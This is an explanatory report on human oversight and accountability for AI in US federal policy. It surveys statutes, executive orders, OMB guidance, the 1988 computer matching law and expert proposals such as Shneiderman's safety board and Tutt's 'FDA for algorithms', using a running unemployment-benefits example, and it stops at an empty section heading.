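# Human oversight and accountability for AI in United States federal policy

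## What do oversight and accountability mean in federal AI policy, and who can require them?

Federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States consists of a few statutes, a larger number of presidential orders and directives to agencies, and some standards and agreements that impose no legal duty. Since 2016, a good part of it has concerned human oversight, meaning a named person's ability and duty to understand, question, override or stop an AI system. Much of the rest concerns accountability, meaning that someone must explain a system's results and bear consequences if they are wrong or unlawful. The policy covers the government's own use of AI, including in benefits offices and the armed forces, and to a lesser degree the companies that build AI systems.

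### The terms, in one benefits case

Suppose a state pays unemployment benefits to a woman who lost her job in March. In June, a computer program compares the state's list of claimants with a national database of new hires, finds her Social Security number there, and flags her as employed. The payments should stop if she has started a job. But the flag could be wrong because an employer typed a wrong digit or offered her a job that then fell through, and stopping the payments would then take rent money from someone who still qualifies for benefits.

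The agency can involve people in this process in different ways. A caseworker may review and decide every flagged claim, which is often called having a human "in the loop". The program may instead stop payments by itself while a supervisor watches the results and steps in when something seems wrong, which is called having a human "on the loop". Or the program may act alone, so that no one considers the case until the woman calls to complain.

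These labels don't guarantee effective oversight. A caseworker who has to clear two hundred flags in a morning, and sees nothing on the screen except the flag, is nominally in the loop but cannot properly review the cases. The definition of oversight above therefore includes both an ability and a duty. The caseworker needs the information, time and authority to disagree with the program, and must be accountable for using them.

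An impact assessment, done before any of this, is a written study of the system's purpose, data, expected benefits and risks to people. Here it might cover how often employers' reports of new hires are wrong. In an audit, people who don't run the system check it against stated criteria. Auditors might take a sample of 500 flagged claims and find out how many of the claimants were really working. Neither is enough for accountability, which requires an official to tell the woman why her payments stopped and correct the mistake, and somebody to face consequences if the agency broke the law.

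The main chapter on AI in the United States Code, *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), does not define human oversight, audit, impact assessment or accountability, though it defines eleven other terms, from "agency head" to "machine learning". It does list "accountability and legal rights" among the subjects on which an advisory committee is to advise the President.

### Six instruments, from strongest to weakest

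Whether anyone can make the agency put a competent caseworker into that process depends on the kind of document that contains the demand.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Anyone Congress names in it: agencies, companies, individuals | Courts, and agencies to which Congress gives the power | Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down, or its own end date arrives |
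| Regulation | Those within reach of the statute behind it | The agency that issued it, and courts | The agency writes a new rule, usually after public comment; a court or Congress can also overturn it |
| Executive order | Officials of the executive branch | The President, by supervising them | The same or a later President revokes it; a court can block it and Congress can override it |
| OMB memorandum | Executive agencies | The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | OMB replaces or withdraws it |
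| Voluntary standard | Nobody, until a law, order or contract adopts it | Whoever adopted it | Its publisher withdraws it, or users drop it |
| Voluntary accord | Its signatories, by promise | Public and political pressure | A signatory walks away |

Statutes last longest, but some expire. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative, a research and coordination program that Congress created, ends ten years after January 1, 2021, unless Congress extends it.

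Executive orders are quicker to issue than statutes and easier to revoke, since a president can rescind one without a vote in Congress. Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page on a 2025 AI order describes them as written presidential instructions that direct executive branch officials to take or stop an action on policy or management. They affect private companies mostly indirectly, for instance through the terms on which the government buys software. President Biden signed the broadest order on AI, number 14110, on October 30, 2023. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, through Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* recounts.

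The boilerplate at the end of an executive order matters as much for accountability as the order's commands, because it limits who can enforce them. President Obama's order on open government data, reprinted in the notes to the United States Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, is typical. Its closing section says it creates no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity" against the government. Independent agencies, which Congress set at some distance from the President, "are requested to adhere" to it. So if a President orders agencies to have a person review every benefit cut and one agency ignores the order, the President can dismiss or overrule the officials concerned, but a claimant who loses money generally cannot sue without relying on a statute, a regulation or the Constitution.

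The Privacy Act of 1974, which covers the records that agencies keep about people, illustrates the difference. A person may ask an agency to correct a record. The agency must acknowledge the request within ten working days, then promptly make the correction or explain its refusal. If a reviewing official also refuses, the person can go to court.

Although OMB memoranda rank below executive orders, they contain the most detailed safeguards for the government's own AI, including the "minimum practices" that agencies must follow in consequential uses. A memorandum can specify tests, training and appeals that Congress has not written into law, but the next OMB director can rewrite all of these requirements.

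A voluntary standard can also become binding if an agency writes it into a contract, because the supplier then has to meet it or breach the contract. An accord becomes binding only if someone turns its promises into law or contract terms. The main current example is the White House accord on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems), which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

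### The bodies involved

Congress passes laws, approves funding and can question officials in hearings. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, prepares the federal budget and instructs agencies on how to carry out laws and presidential orders. The Office of Science and Technology Policy, also part of the Executive Office, advises the President on science and technology and, under the 2020 AI statute, coordinates AI research across agencies.

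The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and voluntary standards, including those for AI. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies on behalf of Congress. Inspectors general do similar work inside individual agencies, where they look for fraud, waste and abuse. Both can publish critical findings and recommend changes, but neither can order an agency to shut down a system. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead oversees businesses. It enforces consumer protection law and can bring cases against companies for unfair or deceptive practices, whether or not AI was involved.

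### What counts as AI, and what to call it

Section 9401 of title 15 of the United States Code defines artificial intelligence as "a machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined ..." produce "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, these systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

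This definition is broad enough to include a program that only makes recommendations to a caseworker, as well as one that stops payments by itself. It also sets no minimum level of sophistication, so a simple statistical model that ranks claims by risk of fraud can qualify. But a program that only looks for the same Social Security number in two lists arguably builds no model, so it may fall outside the definition even though its output can cause someone to lose a benefit.

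The wording formally applies only within its own chapter, but presidents have also used it in their orders, including one published on January 31, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) and the order that changed the name of the technology.

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on the same day as the accord. The two documents are separate (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording until someone with the power to amend them does so.

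The order uses "Super Intelligence" to mean whatever section 9401 already defines as artificial intelligence, including the modest fraud-ranking model. Researchers and companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The new name did not add or remove any agency's oversight duties.

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in the statute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The deadline was November 28, 2026. No draft appears to have become public by December 6, when *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the order's borrowed definition as the current one. Kratsios may have submitted a draft privately, since he was not asked to publish it.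 Either way, only Congress can change section 9401. If it adopted a narrower definition, any safeguard tied to that definition would cover fewer systems.

The renaming also shows how far an executive order reaches. Giella found that most executive agencies have complied, though unevenly. Half of the twelve Energy Department science projects in one announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. NIST said it was updating its communications. California's governor, whom the President cannot direct, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would ignore the new term except for models at or near actual superintelligence. "Artificial intelligence" is still the term in the statutes, so it remains the safer one for describing what the law requires.

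### A human check from 1988

The duty to have someone check a computer's output before acting on it is much older than AI policy. In 1977 the federal welfare department ran "Project Match", which compared federal payroll records with the welfare rolls to find government employees receiving improper payments. Such comparisons spread, and by the 1980s Congress worried that agencies were penalizing people based on inaccurate data, so it amended the Privacy Act in 1988. In *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, Ortiz (2022) explained how the 1988 law works.

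The law applies to a "matching program". For benefits, that means a computerized comparison of two or more automated systems of records, or of one such system with state or local records, to check eligibility for a federal benefit program or recover money paid under one. Federal benefit programs include those that states run on the federal government's behalf.

In the case of the woman with the flagged claim, the state agency and the federal Department of Health and Human Services, which holds the new-hire database, need a written matching agreement well before June. A Data Integrity Board inside the department must approve it. The agreement normally comes with a cost-benefit analysis, which resembles an impact assessment but covers mostly financial effects. A notice must appear in the Federal Register 30 days before matching starts, and applicants for the benefit must be told that the government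 may compare their data.

Once the program produces a match, the agency may not suspend, reduce, terminate or finally deny the benefit until it has independently verified the information. The original 1988 text required the agency to establish, where applicable, the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when. A caseworker can meet the verification requirement by calling the employer and learning that the woman never started work, but not by looking at the flag again and clicking "confirm". Under its agreement with the department, the state must also acknowledge that the database is "not conclusive evidence" of anyone's employment.

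If verification confirms the finding, the agency must notify the woman and give her time to contest it. She has 30 days unless the program's rules set another period.

Congress loosened the verification rule in 1990. The Data Integrity Board of the agency receiving the data may now waive it if the information is limited to the person's identity and the amount of benefits the source agency pays them, and if the board has a "high degree of confidence" that the information is accurate. The reasoning is that an agency probably knows what it pays out. An employer's report of a new hire would not seem to qualify, because it isn't about benefits the source agency pays.

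The House Committee on Government Operations allowed the waiver but defended the principle behind the rule. It wrote that people's rights should not be "affected automatically by computers without human involvement" and that nobody should lose a benefit over a "raw hit". It also wrote that there could be "no general presumption that information obtained from a computer is necessarily correct".

Supervision of this scheme has been uneven. OMB proposed guidance in 1991 on what counts as a high degree of confidence but never issued a final version. GAO found in 2014 that agencies disagreed about which matches the law covered, partly because OMB's guidance was unclear. OMB's regular reports to Congress on the subject effectively stopped after Congress passed two laws in the 1990s to reduce reporting. The boards still report each year to their agency heads and to OMB.

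The law also has large gaps. It protects only citizens and permanent residents. It exempts many tax matches, some law enforcement investigations, and matches by the Department of Health and Human Services or its inspector general to find potential fraud, waste and abuse. Ortiz notes that it does not apply to matches involving nongovernment parties and data, which leaves out information an agency buys from a commercial broker. The law defines matching as comparing sets of records, so a model that reads a single benefits file and scores each claimant for likely fraud is probably not a matching program. The woman could lose her payments because of such a score without the 1988 law requiring anyone to call her employer.

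## What did the first reports and experts recommend?

The 1988 law on computer matching probably doesn't cover models that score people, and by 2016 some American judges were consulting such scores in bail and sentencing hearings. That year the Obama White House and a few outside experts began to propose checks on such systems. By March 2021, a professional society, the House of Representatives and a national commission had added their own proposals. Courts could not enforce any of these recommendations.

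### Careful use and expert regulators

The Obama administration's main statement on AI was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council, through which federal departments coordinate science policy, drew on five public workshops and 161 written comments. It made 23 recommendations and published a separate plan for federal research alongside the report.

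Two of the recommendations apply directly to cases like that of the woman with the flagged benefits claim. The council advised agencies that use AI in consequential decisions about individuals to "take extra care to ensure the efficacy and fairness of those systems" through verification and validation, or testing whether a system works as designed and whether the design suits the real task. It also advised agencies to review the terms of their grants to states and localities. AI products bought with federal grants for such decisions should produce results in a "sufficiently transparent fashion" and come with evidence that they are effective and fair. For example, a federal agency could make test results a condition of a grant that a state uses to buy a program that scores claimants for fraud.

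The council retold an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt that shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Suppose a website trains a model to spot false names. Invented names are often unique, so the model learns to flag unique first names. It will then flag people from a small ethnic group with its own naming customs more often, even though the data represent the population correctly and nobody meant to single them out. Because the group is small, the model's overall accuracy can still be high. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended making a long list of possible bad outcomes and designing tests for each.

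Some workshop participants wanted more than testing. One compared AI to an administrative agency, which receives authority because of its expertise but must respect due process, disclose what it does and stay within set limits. Some speakers called for a similar theory of accountability for decisions delegated to machines. The 23 recommendations include no such theory, no requirement that agencies have a named person review each decision, and no right to an explanation or an appeal for the person affected.

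The council was hopeful about people and machines working together. It cited a study of lymph node images in which the error rate was 7.5 percent for an AI system, 3.5 percent for a human pathologist, and 0.5 percent for the two combined. The result may not carry over to a benefits office, because a caseworker may see only that the system flagged a case, while a pathologist can examine the same image the system analyzed.

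For AI products that companies sell, the National Science and Technology Council advised regulators to start by checking whether existing rules already covered the risk. Most people who sent comments thought broad regulation of AI was unwise at that time. The council wanted regulators to involve senior technical experts in their decisions, by hiring them or borrowing them from universities and other governments. It also asked the Transportation Department to work with industry on sharing safety data. Airlines already shared incident data, but carmakers had no comparable system, and nobody consistently collected reports of near misses on the road.

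The council asked companies to keep the government informed about their progress, including whether they were likely to reach important milestones soon, but proposed no penalty for refusing. It also urged AI and safety professionals to develop a mature field of AI safety engineering, and the government to finish a single policy on autonomous weapons. The council expected AI with the full range of human abilities to be at least decades away, and wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". That probably helps explain why it asked so little of the leading companies.

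### Checks before, during and after use

In November 2016, Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist who studies how people use computers, proposed a National Algorithm Safety Board in an opinion article for the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. He wanted a board outside the companies and agencies to review how important programs work, investigate their failures and tell the public what it found, according to Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars*.

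Shneiderman (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability*, a set of lecture slides, divided the work into three kinds of check and pointed to institutions that already did something similar:

- **Planning oversight** takes place before use. In Science Friday's *Can You Hold An Algorithm Accountable?*, Shneiderman compared it to a zoning board reviewing the plans for a house, followed by an inspector who certifies that people may live there.
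- **Continuous monitoring** takes place during use. His model was the Federal Reserve, whose examiners keep watch over banks.
- **Retrospective analysis** follows a failure. His model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and publishes the causes.

In the benefits case, reviewers would ask before launch how the state planned to catch employers' typing errors. Monitors would then track how many flags were wrong. If the program cut off thousands of people by mistake, investigators would find out why and publish a report so other states could learn from it.

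Shneiderman also wanted to change who pays for failures. Software contracts often protect the developer from liability with a "hold harmless" clause, or provide the program "as is". He argued for contracts that make responsibility clear.

The board's strength would depend on its independence, its power to subpoena evidence and its means of enforcing recommendations. Shneiderman listed all three but left them undecided. The transportation board can compel witnesses to testify, but it cannot order an airline to change anything. An algorithm board with the same powers could explain a failure and embarrass those responsible, but it would leave penalties to regulators and courts.

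In 2019, Shneiderman suggested that the board might instead be a "SWAT team" of algorithm experts who join other agencies' investigations, GeekWire reported. In *Do We Need a National Algorithms Safety Board?* (2023), he still left open whether a new board or existing agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), should do the job.

### Human control, audit trails and responsibility

A safety board can't investigate much without records. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) combined advice on record-keeping with an argument about what human control means.

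Engineers had long described automation as a ladder. In a version that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, the computer offers no help at level 1. At level 5 it carries out a suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. Each step up adds automation and takes away human control. Shneiderman thought a system could have a lot of both, so he put them on separate scales. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated, yet it lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in organs that are hard to reach.

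He did not want people to have full control of every system. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so its safety depends on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of airbags in use. A lock that stops a drunk driver from starting a car deliberately takes control away. But he warned about excessive automation, and his main example was the Boeing 737 MAX. Its automatic flight-control system relied on a single sensor, and the user manual did not describe the system. Boeing had not trained pilots to override it, so they had the authority to act but did not know how.

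To put these ideas into practice, Shneiderman (2020), in *Governance Structures for Human-Centered AI*, listed 15 measures at three levels:

- **The software team** keeps audit trails, follows sound engineering workflows, tests for accuracy and bias, and builds screens that explain results to users.
- **The organization** commits its leaders to safety, hires and trains for it, reports failures and near misses, runs internal review boards and follows industry standards.
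- **The industry** submits to independent oversight by government regulators, accounting firms that audit systems, insurers that compensate for failures, civil society groups, and professional and research bodies.

The review article *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes government regulation as a separate fourth level. Shneiderman's own list includes it as one of five outside checks, and most of the other measures could start without a new law.

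An audit trail is a detailed log of what a system did, like an aircraft's flight data recorder. Shneiderman pointed to "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms lost billions of dollars within minutes. Market managers could often repair the damage if they had adequate logs of the trades. In a benefits office, a log could record which employer's report triggered the flag, which caseworker saw it and how many seconds the caseworker took to click "confirm".

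Critics doubted that software teams working to tight deadlines would have time for such practices, and expected commercial pressure to weaken companies' commitment to safety. Shneiderman responded by proposing that companies publish annual safety reports, with standard measures and independent oversight. His proposal leaves open who would make an unwilling company take part.

The US public policy council (USACM) of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, addressed responsibility more directly in its *Principles for Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability*, published in January 2017. ACM SIGAI's *National Press Club USACM Panel* (2017) lists the seven principles as awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing.

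Under the accountability principle, an institution is responsible for the decisions of the algorithms it uses, even if it can't explain in detail how they reach their results. A benefits agency could not excuse wrongly cutting off someone's benefits by saying that the vendor's model was too complex to understand. Auditability means recording models, data and decisions so that auditors can examine them when someone suspects harm. Under the data provenance principle, builders should describe how they collected their training data, but they may restrict access to it to protect privacy or trade secrets, or to stop people from gaming the system.

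The council wanted regulators to encourage ways for people to question decisions and obtain redress, but it did not call for a legal right to either. Its chair, Stuart Shapiro, acknowledged in ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* that following the whole list "cannot guarantee that there will be no biased algorithms or biased outputs".

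### Approval before sale

Andrew Tutt, a Justice Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued for a regulator that could keep dangerous algorithms off the market. He published a short version of the argument in March 2016. The full version, *An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017), begins with the claim that machine-learning systems fail in ways that even their makers struggle to predict or explain.

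One of his examples is IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". IBM's engineers could offer several explanations, but they didn't know which was right and had no easy way to teach Watson not to repeat the mistake. Another is a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to brake for a truck turning across its path. The sensors may have missed the truck, the software may have mistaken it for an overhead sign, or the car may have detected it correctly but been unable to stop in time.

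Tutt therefore concluded that criminal law and lawsuits would not be enough. Both mostly apply after someone has been hurt, and fault is hard to prove when nobody can say what went wrong. He wanted a federal agency with expert staff, some political independence and uniform national rules.

*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2016) proposed an agency with more power over more dangerous algorithms. The agency could classify algorithms by complexity, set standards for their performance, design and liability, and require companies to disclose how their systems work. For the riskiest products, such as software for self-driving cars, it could block sales until trials had shown that they were safe and effective. The maker would also have to take satisfactory measures against harmful misuse. Programs that recommend films or soap would not need this approval, because their failures do little harm.

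Tutt's proposal fits cars and medical devices better than government offices. Its approval rule would apply to algorithms that someone sells or distributes, so a state that built its own fraud-detection model might not need approval. But Tutt also wrote of an agency that would supervise how organizations use algorithms, which could cover such a model.

### Congress and its national security commission

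Members of Congress were more cautious. *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018) summarized hearings that a House subcommittee on information technology had begun that February. Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee, and Robin Kelly of Illinois was its senior Democrat. They described AI as an immature technology and advised agencies to review how existing privacy law applied to it and update regulations where necessary. They also wanted federal, state and local agencies that use AI in consequential decisions to make sure the algorithms were accountable and open to inspection. They thought new regulation should wait until there was a widely agreed way to measure the safety and security of AI products.

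The House agreed to House Resolution 1250 by unanimous consent on December 8, 2020. Such a resolution states only the "sense of the House" and does not change the law. It describes a review of existing regulatory frameworks as the "starting point for Federal oversight of artificial intelligence" (Congressional Record, 2020).

In a resolution, the House gave congressional committees the job of identifying which laws already applied to AI, finding the gaps and regularly overseeing the executive branch's AI policies. Agencies were to develop policies for identifying the data used to train their algorithms and the data those algorithms analyzed. National security agencies were to prioritize AI for noncritical tasks until the systems were reliable and secure enough for more critical ones. The House also found that federal programs "should have necessary safeguards and oversight processes", but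 it did not specify any, such as human review or appeals for claimants.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence gave more specific advice in its final report of March 2021. Congress had created the commission in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. One of the report's central ideas was "justified confidence", meaning that people should rely on a system only as far as the evidence about its performance supports. For example, an analyst who knows that a program identifies ships well in clear weather but poorly in fog should trust it more in clear weather.

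To build such confidence, the commission wanted experts from several fields to assess a system's risks, and engineers to limit the damage a failure could do. It recommended that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, provide standards and measurements and keep them current, and that each department critical to national security appoint a senior official for responsible AI. It also called for auditing and reporting requirements, a way for staff to raise concerns, and a grievance process for people affected by AI systems.

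The commission asked Congress to require the intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) to assess risks and effects on civil liberties when they introduced or substantially changed AI systems that affect Americans. It also recommended independent testing, a review of how people could seek redress from Homeland Security and the FBI, and guidance from the Attorney General on AI and due process. These protections were stronger than anything in the House resolution, but they applied to national security agencies and would not have helped someone with an unemployment claim.

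### A new regulator, or existing agencies with better experts?

Almost everyone supported testing, and several proposals called for records that outsiders could examine. The main disagreement was over who should have the power to require tests and records, and whether that power should include stopping a system before it had harmed anyone.

The case for having existing agencies oversee AI is that they know the settings where it is used. A highway regulator understands braking distances, and a benefits agency knows how often employers file inaccurate reports. The same statistical method can pose very different risks on a highway and in a benefits program. The National Science and Technology Council also worried that new rules could raise costs and delay useful products, including automated cars that might prevent many of the deaths human drivers cause.

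Tutt considered regulation by the states and by existing federal agencies, and found both inadequate. He argued that the complexity, opacity and danger of the new algorithms called for a central body of experts. He expected resistance, noting that the FDA had also met some at first, and that the country created the agency and extended its reach only after several serious tragedies. He did not want to wait for similar tragedies involving AI.

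The council's own finding that technical capacity varied enormously between agencies offers some support for Tutt. The National Institutes of Health had a research and development budget of more than $30 billion, while the Labor Department, which oversees state unemployment insurance, had one of $14 million. Recruiting a few experts would help, but an agency with a research budget that small would still struggle to test a vendor's model independently.

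Critics of a central regulator raised different problems. The AI Now Institute, a research group, later warned in *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* of "check-box certification", in which companies complete the required paperwork without making their products safer. A new agency could also distract from enforcement under existing law, and the companies it regulates could come to dominate it.

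The comparison with medicines also has a weakness. A drug's formula stays the same after approval, and its label states what it is for. But software makers update their products constantly, and one general-purpose model may write poems for one customer and screen job applicants for another. A regulator would have to decide which updates and uses need a new trial. Tutt's test, whether algorithms are safe and effective "for their intended use", works best when an algorithm has only one intended use.

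Shneiderman's safety board would avoid part of the dispute, since it could investigate across sectors without taking over existing regulators' work. Some members of Congress preferred the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, which would have required companies to study their own systems. Neither idea had become law by March 2021.

### The measures proposed

| Measure | Who was to act, and by what means | Proposed by |
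|---|---|---|
| Test AI used in decisions about individuals | Federal agencies, through verification and validation | National Science and Technology Council |
| Require transparency and evidence of fairness from AI bought with grants | Federal agencies, through grant terms | National Science and Technology Council |
| Bring technical experts into regulatory decisions | Existing regulators, through hiring and staff exchanges | National Science and Technology Council |
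| Review plans, monitor use and investigate failures | An independent safety board | Shneiderman |
| Keep audit trails and report near misses | Software teams and their managers, as normal practice | Shneiderman |
| Audit AI systems and compensate for failures | Accounting firms and insurers | Shneiderman |
| Take responsibility for algorithmic decisions and record them for audit | Institutions that use algorithms, voluntarily | USACM |
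| Approve the riskiest algorithms before sale | A new federal agency with legal power to block sales | Tutt |
| Make algorithms in consequential decisions open to inspection | Federal, state and local agencies | Hurd and Kelly |
| Find and address gaps in existing law | Congressional committees, through reviews and oversight | House Resolution 1250 |
| Assess risks, audit systems and hear grievances | National security agencies, partly under new statutory duties | National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence |

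## What has Congress enacted, and what research has the government paid for?

By March 2021, when the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issued its final report, Congress had passed three AI statutes, including the defense act that created the commission. It has since passed two statutes on how agencies buy and use AI, a criminal law that covers AI-generated sexual images, and a growing number of AI provisions in the annual defense acts. Almost all of these laws direct federal officials. None requires a company to test a model before releasing it to the public, or a caseworker to call an employer before stopping someone's unemployment benefits. The 1988 computer matching law still comes closest to requiring such a call.

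| Statute | Main commands | Whom it binds | Main deadlines | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2019 defense act (August 2018) | Coordinate military AI; set up the national security commission | Defense Department | One year to name a coordinating official | Commission closed in October 2021 |
| AI in Government Act (December 2020) | Write guidance on agencies' use of AI, and plans to follow it | OMB and agencies | Guidance by September 2021 | Updates continue into the 2030s |
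| National AI Initiative Act (January 2021) | Coordinate research, take outside advice, write a voluntary risk framework | The President, research agencies and NIST | Framework by January 2023 | January 2031 |
| AI Training Act (October 2022) | Train staff who buy and manage AI | OMB | October 2023, then yearly | October 2032 |
| Advancing American AI Act (December 2022) | List AI uses publicly; protect rights in AI contracts | OMB and most civilian agencies | First inventories by February 2023 | Late 2027 to early 2028 |
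| TAKE IT DOWN Act (May 2025) | Don't publish intimate images without consent; remove them on request | Individuals and online platforms | Platforms by May 2026 | None |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act (December 2025) | Assess major military AI systems; plan for more advanced ones | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Varies by section | Varies by section |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the only one of these laws whose central duties carry a penalty. It covers both real images and AI-made fakes, and platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Offenders can go to prison, and the FTC can bring cases against platforms. But the act regulates people who publish images and sites that host them, so a company that only builds an image model has no new duties under it.

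### Guidance, training and inventories

The fiscal 2019 defense act defined AI in five alternative parts, and agencies still use that definition. One part covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", or that learn from experience. Meeting any one part is enough, so an agency can't escape the definition by closely supervising the system.

Both later statutes on agencies' use of AI use this definition, as the notes in the United States Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works* show. They don't use the definition in section 9401, which Michael Kratsios had to reconsider after the "Super Intelligence" order. If Congress narrowed only section 9401, the two statutes would still cover the same systems.

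The AI in Government Act of 2020 gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum on buying and using AI, and required it to publish a draft for comment first. The memorandum had to set out which officials were responsible and identify good ways to find and reduce discrimination. It also had to cover the data behind agencies' algorithms, as House Resolution 1250 had recommended less than three weeks earlier. Each agency then had 180 days to post a plan for following the memorandum, or a written statement that it neither used AI nor expected to.

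OMB issued its memorandum in March 2024, about two and a half years late. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the delay held up other agencies because they could not plan to follow guidance that OMB had not issued. The act sets no penalty for missing a deadline. OMB must update the memorandum every two years, next by April 2027. The act also created an AI Center of Excellence to advise agencies, but only for five years, which ended on December 27, 2025.

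The AI Training Act requires OMB to provide yearly training on how AI works, what it can do for the government, and its risks, including discrimination and loss of privacy. OMB must also measure participation. The training is for federal employees in program management, engineering and testing, procurement, logistics and cost estimating, though agency heads can add others. Caseworkers aren't on the list, and those who handle unemployment claims usually work for a state. The act could therefore help a federal official choose a better fraud-detection model without teaching the person who reviews the model's flags about its errors.

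The Advancing American AI Act made AI use case inventories a statutory duty. Agencies must list their current and planned uses of AI and publish the lists as far as privacy, law enforcement and security rules allow. A claimant's lawyer could learn from a list that an agency uses a fraud model, though not necessarily how often the model is wrong. The inventory duty excludes the Defense Department, and the whole act excludes the intelligence agencies. The statutory duty runs for five years from early 2023, so it will lapse in early 2028 without new legislation.

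The same act ordered OMB to find a way to make AI contracts protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The act's definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products in which AI is embedded, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". In 2022 this exception probably seemed a sensible way to exclude spellcheckers, but office software now often includes a general-purpose model, and a vendor could argue that the exception covers that too.

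OMB also had to start four AI pilot projects that agencies could use to reduce fraud and improper payments. Before running a pilot, an agency had to evaluate the risks and plan for poor training data, tampering, and the system not working as designed. This comes close to an impact assessment, but Congress didn't require agencies to publish it or to tell the people whose records the system would analyze.

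These statutes are only part of what agencies must track. GAO counted 94 current AI requirements with government-wide reach in laws, orders and guidance as of July 2025. OMB and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which oversee much of this work, declined to meet GAO's auditors for the review, though the science office sent written comments.

### The National AI Initiative Act

On January 1, 2021, Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 defense act, which included the National AI Initiative Act. His objections concerned other parts of the bill. The AI act's purposes are to keep the United States ahead in AI research, make it the world leader in developing and using trustworthy AI, prepare workers for AI, and coordinate civilian, military and intelligence research. Its full text is in the *National AI Initiative Act* entry in AGORA, Georgetown University's database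 of AI laws.

The act uses the word "trustworthy" throughout but leaves its definition to NIST, which had two years to work on a voluntary risk management framework with common definitions for properties such as safety, explainability, fairness and privacy. NIST published the framework in January 2023. Congress barred the framework from requiring specific technology products or services, and the act does not require any company to use it. The Energy Secretary, however, must review how the department manages risk in AI projects and issue any policies needed to match the framework.

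The act placed a coordinating office inside the Office of Science and Technology Policy to run the initiative. The office deals with agencies, companies and the public, including civil rights and disability rights groups. An interagency committee writes the strategic plan, proposes a coordinated budget and reports to Congress each year on spending. Neither the office nor the committee can order an agency to stop using a system. The act also forbids anyone associated with the initiative to direct or interfere with intelligence activities.

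Congress addressed accountability most clearly in the duties it gave the National AI Advisory Committee, whose members come from universities, companies, civil society and federal laboratories. The committee must advise the President on oversight of AI through "regulatory and nonregulatory approaches" and on "the responsibility for any violations of existing laws by an artificial intelligence system". Tutt and USACM had already raised the question of responsibility, and Congress did not settle it.

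A subcommittee on law enforcement advises on bias, data security and legal rights. Its tasks include considering whether the government's use of facial recognition needs "additional oversight, controls, and limitations". Its advice doesn't bind the police or the President. The interagency committee must consider the advisory committee's recommendations, but it doesn't have to adopt them or publicly explain why it hasn't.

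The advisory committee also started late. Its first report was due by January 1, 2022, under the United States Code, but GAO dates the committee's establishment to April 2022. The committee published its first-year report in May 2023.

The act also created a network of research institutes, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) coordinates. Each award lasts five years and can be renewed after a competitive review. An institute may study one sector, such as health or farming, if part of its work deals with ethics and safety in that sector. It may instead study a problem common to many sectors, and the act gives trustworthiness as an example. Institutes can also build testbeds where users evaluate a system before deploying it.

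Private organizations that accept this money must follow the terms of their grants. The act places no other duties on companies that develop AI. It does not require them to follow the NIST framework, test their systems or keep records.

### What the House had proposed

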